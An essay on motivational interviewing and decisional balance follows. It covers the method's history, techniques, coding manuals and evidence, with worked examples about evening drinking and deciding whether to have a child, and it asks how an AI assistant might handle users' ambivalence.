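# Motivational interviewing and ambivalent users: should an AI assistant resolve, mirror or scaffold mixed feelings?

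## What ambivalence is and how motivational interviewing began

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counselling style for people who both want and do not want to change. The American psychologist William Miller first described it in 1983, for use with problem drinkers, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick over four editions of a textbook. The counsellor asks and listens in a way that leads clients to state their own reasons for changing, rather than telling them why they should. The method has since spread from addiction treatment into medicine, social work, probation, teaching and sport.

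In its usual form, MI favours change. The counsellor leaves the decision with the client but tries to draw out more reasons for the change than against it. Miller (2023), in *The evolution of motivational interviewing*, writes that the method involves "preferentially evoking and reinforcing" what the client says in favour of change. An AI assistant modelled on MI would also favour change.

### Wanting and not wanting

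Ambivalence means having motives both for and against a choice at the same time. In *Conversations about Change*, a chapter from the third edition of their textbook, Miller and Rollnick (2013) describe two forms: wanting and not wanting one thing, and wanting two incompatible things. For example, a parent may look forward to a drink each evening once the children are asleep, and also want to drink less. Another person may be unable to decide whether to have a child, and can picture a good life either way.

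Lack of information is not the main problem for either of them. Miller and Rollnick write that most people who smoke or drink too much know the harm it does, and that most people with diabetes can describe what happens when blood sugar is uncontrolled. SAMHSA's *Motivational Interviewing as a Counseling Style* (2019), a guide for counsellors from the US government's agency for substance use and mental health, also says that ambivalence, rather than a lack of knowledge or skill, often holds clients back. These are clinicians' generalisations, and a person can be both ambivalent and misinformed. But if the parent already knows the risks, hearing them again does not resolve the conflict.

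Indifference lacks one side of the conflict. Some people see little or no reason to change, although others think they should. Perhaps they like things as they are, or have tried before and given up. Miller and Rollnick say that becoming ambivalent would be a step forward for them. They assume that forward means towards the change, which is plausible enough for heavy drinking, but neither direction counts as forward for the person undecided about having a child.

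A parent who has thought about their evening drink and decided to keep it is refusing to change and is no longer ambivalent. Refusal can be hard to tell apart from ambivalence, because an ambivalent person who feels pushed may sound just as firm. Miller therefore separates a client's arguments against the change from what he calls discord, a quarrel with the counsellor that often includes the word "you" ("You're not listening to me"). Discord is a sign that the conversation is going badly, but it is poor evidence of what the client wants.

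### What happens when the helper argues

Suppose a friend tells the parent that drinking every night is a bad habit and it is time to stop. Miller and Rollnick call the impulse behind such advice the righting reflex, the desire to fix what seems wrong with someone, mostly by telling them what to do. (Newer texts, such as Lundahl and Burke's *Understanding and Applying Motivational Interviewing for Psychological Problems* (2025), call it the fixing reflex.) The motive is usually kind, but the parent already holds both sides of the argument. When the friend argues for drinking less, the parent naturally replies with the other side, "Yes, but it is the only hour of the day that is mine." In Guilford Press' *Q&A with the Author*, Miller adds that people commonly reject uninvited advice even when they agree with it.

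Miller and Rollnick think that exchange, in which the friend acts out one side of the conflict, does damage. Their reason, taken from the psychologist Daryl Bem, is that people learn what they believe partly by hearing themselves say it, and trust their own opinions more than anyone else's. A parent who spends ten minutes defending the evening drink may come away more attached to it. The effect doesn't depend on which side is right. A relative who keeps praising family life to the person undecided about having children may prompt them to argue for staying childless, and they may drift that way without making a decision.

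Miller and Rollnick, the founders of motivational interviewing, have run a training exercise in many countries in which one person names a change they have been putting off and a partner explains why and how they should make it. They estimate that about one person in 20 finds this helpful. Most feel angry, defensive, uncomfortable or powerless, and some conclude that they do not want the change after all. This evidence is limited because the people who teach the method run the workshops, and participants can probably guess what they are supposed to feel.

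An experiment by Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993), *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, gives firmer support. They offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session check-up and randomly assigned them to three groups. Counsellors tried to persuade the first group and confronted any resistance. With the second, they listened and drew out the clients' own concerns. The third went on a waiting list. Miller and Rose report in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* that clients whose counsellors listened said about twice as much in favour of change and resisted half as much. The same counsellors worked in both styles, so the result cannot be explained by some counsellors being more likeable than others. In an earlier study by Patterson and Forgatch, resistance rose and fell within sessions as the clinician switched between directing and reflecting.

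The ratios are rough because they come from 42 people in three groups, but in both studies the counsellor's style changed what clients said. It is less clear whether style changes what clients do afterwards. In the 1993 experiment, clients who resisted more also drank more, up to two years later. This is only a correlation, and people who don't intend to cut down may simply argue more.

### From a Norwegian clinic to a fourth edition

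Miller came to this view through an unexpected result. At the University of New Mexico in the late 1970s, he was comparing behavioural treatments for problem drinking. He had trained nine counsellors in the treatment procedures and in empathic listening, a skill from the psychologist Carl Rogers's client-centred therapy. The treatments worked about equally well, but results varied between counsellors. According to Miller and Rose, supervisors' rankings of the counsellors' empathy accounted for two thirds of the variance in clients' drinking after six months (a correlation of 0.82), half after a year and a quarter after two years. Nine counsellors are too few to support firm conclusions, but the findings turned Miller's attention from the treatment procedures to the conversation between counsellor and client.

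By contrast, the usual practice in many American addiction programmes at the time was to treat drinkers as people in denial whose defences the counsellor had to break down. Miller had spent the summer of 1973 on an alcohol ward in Milwaukee. He knew nothing about alcoholism, so he mostly listened, and he found the patients open and well aware of the chaos their drinking caused. He came to suspect that counsellors often produced the "denial" themselves.

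In 1982 Miller took a sabbatical at the Hjellestad Clinic near Bergen, where a group of therapists asked him to show how he would handle their difficult clients. They played the clients themselves and kept interrupting to ask why he had chosen a particular question, or why he had repeated one part of what the client said and not another. Miller recounts that their questions made him state rules he had been following without knowing it. He wrote the rules up as an informal paper and mailed it to colleagues. One of them, Ray Hodgson, edited the journal *Behavioural Psychotherapy* and wanted to print it. Miller objected that he had no data, but Hodgson published the paper in 1983.

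Stephen Rollnick, one of Hodgson's reviewers, first met Miller in 1989, when they had neighbouring offices in Sydney. Rollnick had been teaching MI in Britain but was not sure he was doing it right, and he told Miller to write more about it. Their first book, published in 1991, dealt only with addictive behaviour. Rollnick's main addition to MI was the idea of resolving ambivalence. Accordingly, Rollnick and Miller (1995) defined MI in *What is motivational interviewing?* as a "directive, client-centred counselling style" for changing behaviour by helping clients to explore and resolve ambivalence.

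The later editions, in 2002, 2013 and 2023, were each close to a complete rewrite. The third replaced a list of general principles with the four tasks described below, and widened "change" to include things that are hardly behaviour, such as forgiving someone who has died. Miller told Guilford Press that the fourth is 30% shorter than the third and written for a broader range of helpers. Its opening chapter, *The Mind and Heart When Helping* (Miller and Rollnick, 2023), defines MI as a style of conversation, about growth as well as change, that is meant to build a person's own motivation and commitment. The definition does not include the word "directive", but Miller's review from the same year makes clear that MI still involves favouring one side.

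### The working parts

An MI conversation has four tasks. Engaging means building enough trust that the client wants to talk. Focusing means agreeing on what to talk about, and usually on a target behaviour, which is the specific change being considered. For the parent, that might be drinking only at weekends. Evoking means drawing out the client's own reasons for the change, and this task sets MI apart from other counselling methods. Planning means working out how to make the change. Lundahl and Burke phrase the tasks as questions: shall we walk together, what should the focus be, why would change matter to you, and how might you do it? They advise settling why the change matters before discussing how to make it. Otherwise the order is flexible, and a counsellor may have to rebuild the client's trust or may find halfway through that the goal has changed.

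SAMHSA points out that counsellors can only evoke change talk (anything the client says in favour of the change) once they know which change they mean. Sustain talk, the opposite, is anything the client says in favour of leaving things as they are. These terms are hard to apply to the person undecided about a child. "Have a child" and "settle on not having one" are both possible targets, and a counsellor who picks either has taken a side. "Reach a decision" would be a fairer target, but evoking would then produce reasons to decide, when the person's difficulty is which option to choose. Counsellors who want to stay neutral have a separate procedure, the decisional balance, in which they explore the pros and cons of each option with equal attention.

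The counsellor carries out the tasks with four skills, which trainers abbreviate as OARS:

- **Open questions** invite more than a yes or no. "What would be different if you drank less?" is open; "Do you want to drink less?" is not.
- **Affirmations** name a strength or an effort. SAMHSA's guide prefers "You have worked really hard" to "I am proud of you", because it keeps the attention on the client.
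- **Reflections** are statements that give back what the client said (simple) or seems to mean (complex). If the parent says, "By nine I've had enough of everyone," a simple reflection is "You're worn out by nine." A complex one might be "The drink is when nobody needs you."
- **Summaries** collect several of the client's statements and return them together.

A complex reflection is a guess and can be wrong. In Lundahl and Burke's experience, a wrong guess does little harm when the counsellor has been listening sincerely, since clients tend to correct it and both people understand more. SAMHSA recommends at least two reflections for every open question. Of the counsellor's skills, summarising may allow the most discretion, because the counsellor chooses what to include. A summary can therefore favour one side even though every statement in it came from the client.

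MI also allows advice. The counsellor first finds out what the client already knows and thinks, then asks permission, makes the suggestion and asks how well it suits the client.

When Miller and Rollnick watched trainees at their early workshops, they had the impression that people were using the methods on clients, as if to trick them into changing. They concluded that they had left something out of the training, and began to teach a set of attitudes as well as techniques. The current list, in their 2023 chapter, has four. Partnership treats the client as the expert on their own life. Acceptance means not judging the client, though the practitioner can still disagree. Compassion is the intention to put the client's wellbeing first, rather than a feeling. They added it because the same techniques can serve the practitioner's interests instead. Empowerment means helping people use strengths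 they already have, and includes actively supporting their right to choose.

The same chapter warns that a helper who sets out to persuade or correct someone has already gone wrong, yet the counsellor is supposed to favour one side. The founders in effect answer that the counsellor should do this by choosing what to ask about and what to repeat, never by arguing. Writers on MI differ over how strongly counsellors should do so. SAMHSA's guide, written for addiction treatment, makes evoking change talk and minimising sustain talk the main goal. Lundahl and Burke expect counsellors to favour one side in their questions where a client's health and wellbeing are clearly at stake, and otherwise advise trying to understand both sides.

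### Resolve, mirror or scaffold

A helper can resolve, mirror or scaffold another person's ambivalence. Resolving it means settling the matter or pushing towards one side. Mirroring it means reflecting back what the person says now. Scaffolding means structuring the person's own thinking and leaving the outcome to them. With the parent, resolving might mean recommending two weeks without alcohol, and mirroring might mean saying that they want to cut down but would miss the drink. Scaffolding might start by asking what the drink does for them and whether anything else could do the same. With the undecided person, scaffolding might mean helping them separate their own wishes from those of a partner or a mother, and asking which parts of the decision can wait.

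Miller and Rollnick have a similar-looking scheme of helping styles, in which a helper can direct, follow or guide. MI belongs with guiding, much as a hired guide in a foreign country neither chooses the destination nor trails behind the traveller. But these styles describe how a helper talks, not what outcome the helper is working towards. An MI counsellor asks permission and leaves the choice with the client, but still usually works towards one side of the ambivalence. By the definitions above, MI in its usual form therefore resolves ambivalence, using many of the tools of scaffolding.

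Mirroring is less safe than it looks because the result depends on when the person speaks. Motivation shifts over the day. Lundahl and Burke give the example of someone who has no wish to exercise in the early morning but a strong wish by evening. The parent who writes at nine at night, glass in hand, would get back a different picture of the same conflict if they wrote at seven the next morning.

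This matters for AI assistants built on large language models (LLMs). People consult them about drinking, work, relationships and whether to have children, and any reply handles the user's mixed feelings in some way, even if it only supplies a cocktail recipe. SAMHSA's guide notes that clients who enter an outpatient addiction programme understand that they will discuss alcohol and drugs. Users of a general assistant usually haven't agreed to discuss any particular topic. The parent may ask for a wine recommendation on Friday and for help cutting down on Monday. The undecided person may mention a child only in passing, while asking how big a flat to rent. A model that habitually leans one way can also repeat that habit with everyone who asks, whereas a counsellor who does so affects only their own clients.

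## How a counsellor draws out one side of the conflict

An MI counsellor favours one side of a client's conflict mainly by choosing which of the client's statements to answer. Suppose a client badly wants to quit drinking but doubts that it is possible. *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5* (Houck, Moyers and colleagues), a manual for researchers who classify what people say in recorded sessions, gives two accurate reflections for such a client. Either would show that the counsellor was listening, but reflecting the doubt invites the client to talk about why quitting is hard, while reflecting the wish invites the client to talk about why it matters.

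In evocation, the counsellor chooses many times in a session which side of the client's ambivalence to reflect. The counsellor listens for any statement about the target behaviour, judges which side it favours, and reflects the part that favours change. The counsellor then asks for more, such as an example or what would be different. After several such exchanges, the counsellor summarises the change talk and asks what the client makes of it.

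### Sorting what the client says

Trainers usually list seven kinds of change talk, and each has a counterpart in sustain talk. The examples below are for a parent who drinks every evening and is considering alcohol-free weeknights.

| Kind | In favour of the change | In favour of leaving things as they are |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | "I'd like to wake up clear-headed." | "I want my glass of wine." |
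| Ability | "I could go without on a Tuesday." | "I'd never last until Friday." |
| Reasons | "It's costing us a fortune." | "It's how I switch off." |
| Need | "Something has to change." | "I need it to get through the evening." |
| Commitment | "I'm not drinking this week." | "I'm going to carry on as I am." |
| Activation | "I'm ready to give it a go." | "I'm willing to take my chances." |
| Taking steps | "I've stopped buying it on Mondays." | "I've started buying it by the case." |

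Trainers call the first four kinds preparatory because people can say such things for years without doing anything. Commitment, activation (being ready or willing but not yet promising) and taking steps are closer to action. Coding systems define these categories differently. Houck and colleagues have no category for activation, and they count a realistic option that the client is considering, such as asking a partner not to buy wine, as commitment.

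Much of what clients say favours neither side. Houck and colleagues tell coders to treat a plain report of how often someone drinks as neutral. Stories from years ago are also neutral, even stories about quitting, because they don't show what the client wants now. Less obviously, if a client says they need help because they can't stop alone, coders count this as a statement about ability that weighs against change. When a counsellor asks for a rating of importance or confidence from 0 to 10, an answer of 6 or more is change talk, 4 or less is sustain talk, and 5 is neither. The counsellor has to make these judgements while the client waits for a reply, whereas coders can replay a recording.

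### A conversation about weeknights

In this invented example, the counsellor and the parent have already agreed to talk about weeknight drinking. The counsellor begins, "What has made you think about cutting it out?" Although the question is open, the counsellor is asking only for reasons to change.

The parent says, "I sleep badly when I've had a couple, and the next morning I'm short with the kids. But it's how I switch off." The parent has given two reasons for the change and one against. The counsellor replies, "Breakfast has been getting to you." This is a complex reflection, because the parent has not mentioned any feelings about breakfast. The counsellor has responded to one of the three statements and passed over the others, including the only one in favour of drinking.

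The client replies, "It has. My daughter asked why I'm always cross in the morning. I don't want her to remember me like that." The sentence about the daughter's question is neutral because it reports what someone else thinks, while the last sentence expresses a desire for change. The counsellor asks the client to elaborate on that desire, saying, "How would you like her to remember you?"

"I could be up before her with the toast on if I'd had nothing to drink the night before," the parent says. "But by nine I've no willpower left, and it's hard when my partner opens a bottle." The parent has now made one statement of ability to change and two of inability. The counsellor answers with a double-sided reflection, which restates both sides of the conflict: "You're running on empty by nine, and you want to be the one making the toast."

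The parent takes up the second half and says, "I need to sort it out. I suppose I could ask him to keep the wine for Friday." The first sentence expresses need, and the second counts as commitment under Houck and colleagues' rule about realistic options. The counsellor asks, "How would you put it to him?" The parent has not agreed to do this yet, but describing it in detail may make it seem more possible.

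The parent says, "I'd just ask. I tipped last night's glass down the sink, actually. I'll still want one after a bad day." Tipping the wine away counts as taking steps, and the last sentence expresses a desire to keep drinking. The counsellor says, "That will be up to you," and doesn't ask about the bad days. The counsellor then summarises, "You'd sleep better and be easier on the kids at breakfast. You want your daughter to remember someone who was up first. You poured a glass away last night, and you're thinking of asking your partner to save the wine. Where does that leave you?" The parent says, "I'll do Monday to Thursday and see how it goes," which is a commitment.

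Every item in the summary came from the parent, but the counsellor left out the switching off, the lack of willpower and the partner's bottle.

Researchers often describe a session by its share of change talk, which is the number of change statements divided by the total number of change and sustain statements, leaving out neutral ones. The parent made eight statements for the change and four against it, so the share is 8/12, or 0.67. If the rest of the session added four of each, the totals would be 12 and 8, and the share would be 12/20, or 0.60. The share is easy to compute and compare, but it ignores the strength and order of the statements. A client who began with 12 mild reasons to cut down and finished with 8 flat refusals would also score 0.60.

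### Acknowledging sustain talk without developing it

The counsellor in that conversation never disputed the appeal of the evening drink, but ignoring it might have suggested that nobody was listening. MI counsellors therefore acknowledge sustain talk briefly and don't ask for more. They may respond with a simple reflection, say that the choice is the client's, or pair the sustain talk with something the client said in favour of change. If it persists, they can use "coming alongside", a technique listed in the Center for Care Innovations' *Glossary of MI Terms*, in which they accept the client's theme and reflect it.

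Therapists who try to soften sustain talk before building collaboration often fail, according to the *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015). The manual discusses a training tape on which the counsellor's first 12 responses seem to acknowledge sustain talk, which then increases. Later in the session, once counsellor and client are working together, the counsellor softens it well. A counsellor may have to let the client argue for drinking for a while before the client will listen.

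Moyers and colleagues advise ending a double-sided reflection on the change talk. The thinking is that people tend to answer the last thing they heard. If the counsellor had said, "You want to be the one making the toast, and you're running on empty by nine," the content would have been the same, but the parent might well have talked about exhaustion. Trainers also prefer "and" to "but", because "but" tends to cancel whatever came before it.

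There is some indirect evidence that clients don't respond evenly to both sides. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* analyses 66 sessions with people with schizophrenia. After questions that raised both sides, 36% of the patients' statements were change talk, 19% were sustain talk, and the rest were neutral. This finding is about questions, and it doesn't show that the order of the two sides made the difference.

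### How the MITI scores the lean

Researchers and trainers use the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) to judge how well a session follows the method. Coders name the change goal in advance and listen to a random 20-minute segment. They give four overall ratings from 1 to 5, starting from a default of 3. The ratings for partnership and empathy concern the relationship, and the other two measure how far the counsellor favours change.

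On the scale for cultivating change talk, a counsellor scores 1 for showing no preference for the client's change talk, for example by supplying reasons for change instead of asking for them. A counsellor who often attends to change talk but misses chances to encourage it scores 3, and one who consistently tries to make it deeper, stronger or more frequent scores 5. On the scale for softening sustain talk, a counsellor who consistently brings out more arguments for the status quo scores 1, and one who still favours those arguments but makes some attempts to move away from them scores 3. A counsellor who usually avoids emphasising them scores 4, and one who makes a marked effort to reduce them scores 5.

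The technical score is the average of the two directional scales. Moyers and colleagues suggest that a technical score of 3 is fair and 4 is good, while the average of partnership and empathy should be 3.5 for fair and 4 for good. They also suggest that at least 40% of reflections should be complex for a fair rating and 50% for a good one, and that counsellors should make one reflection per question for fair and two for good. The counsellor in the weeknight conversation asked four questions and made three reflections, counting the summary, which is below the fair ratio, but would probably score well on both directional scales. Moyers and colleagues describe the thresholds as expert opinion without validity data, although they think the evidence is good enough to keep the two thresholds for reflections.

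Even-handed counsellors score badly on the MITI. Giving both sides equal time can limit a counsellor to a 3 for cultivating change talk, and a true decisional balance calls for a low rating on softening sustain talk. Scores of 3 and 2 would average 2.5, which is below fair. But Moyers and colleagues write that a session with little cultivation of change talk may still be highly empathic and clinically appropriate, and that the MITI has limited value when the counsellor has chosen not to influence the client towards any goal.

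They also rule out "making a decision" as a target, because nobody had tested whether coders could reliably score statements such as "settling this would be such a relief". A MITI score would therefore be of little use in assessing a conversation between someone undecided about having a child and either a counsellor or an AI model.

A counsellor can also score high on the softening scale when the client voices no sustain talk at all, because coders cannot tell whether the counsellor skilfully avoided it or the client had none to offer, perhaps having arrived already persuaded.

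### From the counsellor's words to the client's

In the theory behind these scales, which Miller and Rose set out, skilled counselling leads clients to voice more change talk and less sustain talk, and this shift leads them to change their behaviour. Each of these two causal claims needs its own evidence.

The 1993 experiment with problem drinkers is suggestive evidence for the first link, but its listening and confronting styles differed in several ways. The extra change talk may have come more from the absence of confrontation than from evocation.

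Glynn and Moyers (2010), in *Chasing change talk*, came closer to isolating the effect of evocation. In conversations about drinking, their clinicians alternated between evoking change talk and functional analysis, a behavioural technique for tracing what leads up to drinking and what follows from it. Participants voiced more change talk when clinicians were evoking it. Each person went through both phases, so differences in motivation between people cannot explain the result. This is good evidence that evocation causes change talk, at least for the next few minutes.

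Turn-by-turn studies show which remarks have this effect. In the sessions about medication, reflections and questions directed at taking it usually elicited change talk. When therapists asked about not taking it, 58% of the replies were sustain talk and only 8% were change talk. Affirmations and reminders that the choice was the patient's led to a neutral statement nine times out of ten. *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* similarly found that, in treatment for substance use, questions and reflections aimed at change brought out most of the change talk. Change talk followed general MI-consistent remarks, a category that excluded questions and reflections, 44 times, when 43 would be expected by chance.

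So the direction of a question or reflection seems to affect what the client says next more than a generally supportive manner does. This is partly because, if a counsellor asks why someone might want to cut down, any cooperative answer will be change talk. Such an answer may reveal less about the person than if they had said the same thing unprompted.

### From the client's words to later behaviour

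Molly Magill and her colleagues have twice pooled the studies that measure both links. *The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing* (Magill, Gaume and colleagues, 2014) combined 12 studies with 1,004 participants. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) combined 36 studies with 3,025 participants and obtained raw correlations from the researchers for 34 of them, which reduces the risk that unpublished null results distort the average. The table gives the pooled correlations. The 2018 analysis measured risk behaviour at follow-up, so the table reverses the signs in the last three rows of the 2018 column to make a positive number mean improvement in both columns.

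| Correlation between | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| MI-consistent skills and change talk | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| MI-consistent skills and sustain talk | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.40 |
| MI-inconsistent behaviour and change talk | −0.17 | not significant |
| MI-inconsistent behaviour and sustain talk | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Change talk and later improvement | 0.06 (not significant) | not significant |
| Sustain talk and later improvement | −0.24 | −0.19 |
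| Balance of change and sustain talk and later improvement | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The second row doesn't fit the theory's prediction that skilled counsellors will hear less sustain talk, since in the 2018 analysis they heard more. One reason may be that coders count open questions and reflections as MI-consistent whichever side of the conflict they concern, even when a counsellor reflects the pleasures of drinking. Another may be that long sessions with talkative clients contain more of everything coders count. Using proportions instead of counts removes the effect of session length, and in the 2018 analysis the share of MI-consistent behaviour correlated with the share of change talk at only 0.11.

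Sustain talk predicts outcomes better than change talk does. In both analyses, sustain talk was associated with worse outcomes, while the amount of change talk had no significant relationship with later behaviour. But the correlations for sustain talk were only 0.24 and 0.19, so it accounts for roughly 6% and 4% of the variation in people's outcomes.

Multiplying the two links, 0.11 and 0.16, gives a rough estimate of about 0.02 for how much the counsellor's technique affects behaviour through the balance of client talk. This is probably too low, because most of these sessions come from trials whose counsellors had all trained to a high standard. Gaume, McCambridge and colleagues (2014), in *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown*, describe one study in which empathy ratings averaged 6.92 out of 7, so empathy varied too little to correlate much with anything.

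They also describe a study that avoided this problem by using 18 counsellors, from beginners to experts. Young men with hazardous drinking did better than an untreated group only if their counsellor scored high on acceptance, empathy and MI spirit, used more complex reflections, and avoided confrontation and similar lapses. The skills that mattered were mostly listening skills, and the ratings did not isolate how far the counsellor favoured change.

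Some reviewers read the literature more favourably. *Understanding the process of motivational interviewing (2016)* covers 37 studies and concludes that language in favour of change was consistently related to good outcomes. In 2018, Magill and colleagues wrote that the same review found clear support for only two of the seven links it examined and mixed support for the other five.

### Strength and timing

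Counting statements may be the wrong approach. Miller and Rose report that the amount of change talk did not predict outcomes in the 1993 experiment or in a later trial with drug users. The psycholinguist Paul Amrhein then reanalysed the recordings from the drug trial, rating the strength of each statement. On the current version of the scale, "I will probably quit" scores 2 and a statement that leaves no doubt scores 5. Only the strength of commitment directly predicted drug use, though desire, ability, reasons and need predicted commitment.

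The rise in commitment over the session mattered more than its starting level. Some clients who had been using drugs on about 80% of days began the session firmly committed to continuing, ended it committed to abstinence, and mostly stayed abstinent over the following year. Among clients who did badly, commitment to abstinence dropped when the therapist presented their assessment results, and again at the end, when the therapist asked them to agree to a plan. Miller's manual for those sessions required both steps whether or not the client was ready. He and Rose think the therapists weakened these clients' commitment by pressing on.

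Their account is plausible, but they formed it after seeing the results. They write that researchers had first looked at the wrong measure of the wrong variable in the wrong part of the session, and trying that many combinations makes a chance finding more likely. Later studies of gamblers and of people in cognitive behavioural therapy for cocaine use also found that commitment predicted outcomes, but a study in an emergency department found that statements of ability, rather than commitment, predicted them.

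A more recent trial found no such relationship. In *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language*, Llanes, Amastae and colleagues (2025) recruited 150 students who were ambivalent about using cannabis, including some who had never used it. They randomly assigned them to talk with an interviewer in person or to exchange typed messages with one in the next room. The interviewers reflected back what students said and showed empathy but deliberately stayed neutral, asking as many questions about the benefits of cannabis as about its drawbacks. In the face-to-face interviews, students gave a median of 21 reasons for using it and 19 for using less or none, which gives some idea of what ambivalent people say when nobody steers them.

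Typed interviews took three times as long as face-to-face ones (38 minutes against 13) and produced half as many words. After the researchers adjusted for verbosity, the two formats did not differ significantly in change talk, and the difference in sustain talk was borderline. The strength of the students' commitment language added almost nothing to the prediction of cannabis use two months later once earlier use was taken into account (a correlation of 0.03). The relationship differed between formats. After face-to-face interviews, stronger commitment language tended to go with less use, though not significantly, and typed interviews showed no such pattern.

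The trial has weaknesses as a test of the second link. Nearly a third of the students had never used cannabis, so they could not cut down, and a quarter of the sample dropped out before follow-up. The researchers also averaged commitment over the whole interview, whereas Amrhein had found that it was the rise in commitment that mattered. The trial does not test evocation, because the interviewers left it out.

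### Cause or sign

This leaves open whether change talk causes change or only reveals that someone is ready for it. In the training video *Change Talk and Sustain Talk*, Miller himself states the sceptic's view: "Motivated clients get better, and unmotivated clients don't." In their 2009 paper, he and Rose say that chanting "I will change" a hundred times probably wouldn't work. They suggest that a private event, such as a decision or a new acceptance of the problem, may produce both the commitment language and the change in behaviour. On that view, people could change without saying so. This is a considerable retreat from the idea, borrowed from Bem, that clients persuade themselves by hearing themselves argue.

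The drug trial fits the view that change talk is only a sign. Adding MI to treatment made no overall difference, but commitment language still predicted who would stay abstinent. Client language also predicted drinking in therapies that do not try to evoke it. As evidence against this view, Miller and Rose cite an analysis of three treatments for alcohol problems in which both change talk and sustain talk predicted outcomes after the researchers controlled for clients' initial readiness. If talk is only a sign, it must reflect something that the readiness questionnaires missed or something that changed during treatment.

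A decisive test would randomly assign people to conversations that differ only in evocation and then follow their behaviour. In the closest trial in Miller and Rose's review, an MI-based treatment reduced heavy drinking more than non-directive counselling did. They take this as evidence for the directional part of the method, but MI-based treatments of that type also give clients feedback on their own test results, so direction was not the only difference.

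The evidence therefore supports a causal claim about what clients say, but only a correlational one about what they do afterwards. It gives counsellors better reason to avoid provoking sustain talk than to try eliciting more change talk. Similarly, Gaume and colleagues found that in an emergency department, avoiding MI-inconsistent behaviour mattered more than how often counsellors used MI-consistent skills.

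But sustain talk may also be a sign of what makes change difficult, and in that case discouraging it would not help by itself. The parent's remark "it's how I switch off" may have been the best clue to whether the plan would last beyond the first bad day. The counsellor passed over it, as the method recommends, and the parent left with no other way to switch off.

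## How a counsellor stays neutral

A neutral counsellor would have asked the parent about switching off in the evening as carefully as about being cross at breakfast. Counsellors call this equipoise, a conscious decision not to favour any outcome. Miller and Rose (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing and Decisional Balance*, point out that a counsellor can have an opinion and still do this. A doctor who would choose surgery can still take a cancer patient through the alternatives without steering. But an opinion can easily influence what a counsellor asks about and repeats, so Miller and Rose recommend following a fixed procedure, the decisional balance.

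### Two columns, sixteen cells, four boxes

In 1772 Joseph Priestley asked his friend Benjamin Franklin for advice on a difficult decision, and Franklin replied by describing his own method. He thought such decisions were hard mainly because people never have all the reasons for and against in mind at once, so they lean towards whichever side they are thinking about at the moment. He would divide half a sheet of paper into two columns, Pro and Con, and spend three or four days noting reasons as they occurred to him. Then he estimated their weights. Where one reason on each side seemed equal, he struck out both. If one pro was worth two cons, he struck out all three, and if two cons were worth three pros, he struck out all five. He looked at which reasons were left, waited another day or two in case he thought of anything important, and decided.

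The waiting matters as much as the columns, because the parent would write one list at nine in the evening and another at seven the next morning, and Franklin's sheet would hold both. A list that someone draws up in one sitting, with a counsellor or a chatbot, may leave out what they would have written at another time.

The psychologist Irving Janis published a more elaborate version in 1959, and he and Leon Mann developed it in their 1977 book *Decision Making*. They wanted people to regret their important choices less, and held that nothing mattered more for this than a thorough, unbiased look at both sides. For each option, the client lists gains and losses for themselves and for other people, first in practical terms and then in feelings and values. That makes eight categories per option and sixteen for a choice between two. Later researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method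 for finding which answers tend to go together, and merged the sixteen categories into four: the advantages and disadvantages of changing and of staying the same.

The HSE's *Decisional Balance Tool*, a worksheet from Ireland's health service, uses a typical four-box grid with one question per box: what smokers like about smoking, what concerns them about it, what would concern them about quitting, and what the benefits of quitting would be. Below the grid, smokers rate how ready they are to quit, how confident they are that they could, and how important quitting is to them. They aren't asked to rate how important it is to them to carry on smoking, so the worksheet as a whole leans towards quitting, even though the grid is even-handed.

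### A child or no child

Miller and Rose say a counsellor might use a decisional balance with, for example, young adults who are undecided about parenthood. The table fills in Janis and Mann's sixteen cells with invented answers from such a person.

| Consequences | Child: gains | Child: losses | No child: gains | No child: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical, for me | Company when I'm old | Sleep and money | I can take the job abroad | Fewer people to call on when I'm old |
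| Practical, for others | My niece has a cousin nearby | My partner works longer hours | I have time to look after my mother | My niece has no one to play with at family dinners |
| Feelings and values, for me | I bring someone up | I lose the quiet I live for | I stay free to change my life | I never find out what sort of parent I'd be |
| Feelings and values, for others | My mother is overjoyed | My partner feels rushed | My partner is relieved | My mother is heartbroken |

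The counsellor should give every cell of the decisional balance grid the same attention. If the counsellor responds to "I bring someone up" with a reflection and two follow-up questions, "I lose the quiet I live for" should get the same. The counsellor should also vary which side comes last in a double-sided reflection.

The four-box version would put the mother's joy next to the person's own wish to raise a child, as if they were the same kind of reason. With sixteen cells, the person can see that the whole bottom row concerns other people's feelings. The researchers dropped this distinction when they merged the cells, but it may be the most useful part of the exercise for someone trying to separate their own wishes from a partner's or mother's.

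To apply Franklin's method, the person first has to remove duplicates. "My mother is overjoyed" and "My mother is heartbroken" are the same reason seen from opposite sides, and counting both would double its weight. After merging these and dropping the minor entries, the person might have three reasons for having a child (bringing someone up, company in old age and the mother's happiness) and four against (the job abroad, the quiet, the lost sleep and money, and the partner's reluctance).

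The person judges company in old age to be worth about as much as the sleep and money, and strikes them all out. Raising a child seems worth as much as the job abroad and the quiet together, so those three go too. That leaves the mother's happiness against the partner's reluctance, which weighs more, so the answer is not to have a child.

The result is correct given those weights, but it is a strange basis for the decision, because the person's own reasons have cancelled out and only two other people's feelings remain. A small change in the weights could also reverse it. If bringing someone up seems worth slightly more the next morning than the job and the quiet combined, those reasons no longer cancel. If the last two reasons had weighed the same, every reason would have been crossed out. Franklin's method works when people know how much of one thing they would give up for another. Someone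 undecided about a child mostly doesn't know that, so the exercise may be more useful for identifying the comparison the decision depends on than for making that comparison.

The traditional research score for a decisional balance is an unweighted proportion, which ignores how important each item is. *Decisional Balance*, a study of heavy-drinking undergraduates, contrasts it with a proportion that takes importance into account. Three of the seven reasons above favour a child, so the unweighted proportion would be 0.43 whether the wish to bring someone up was a passing thought or the person's strongest feeling.

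### Why "exploring ambivalence" left the definition

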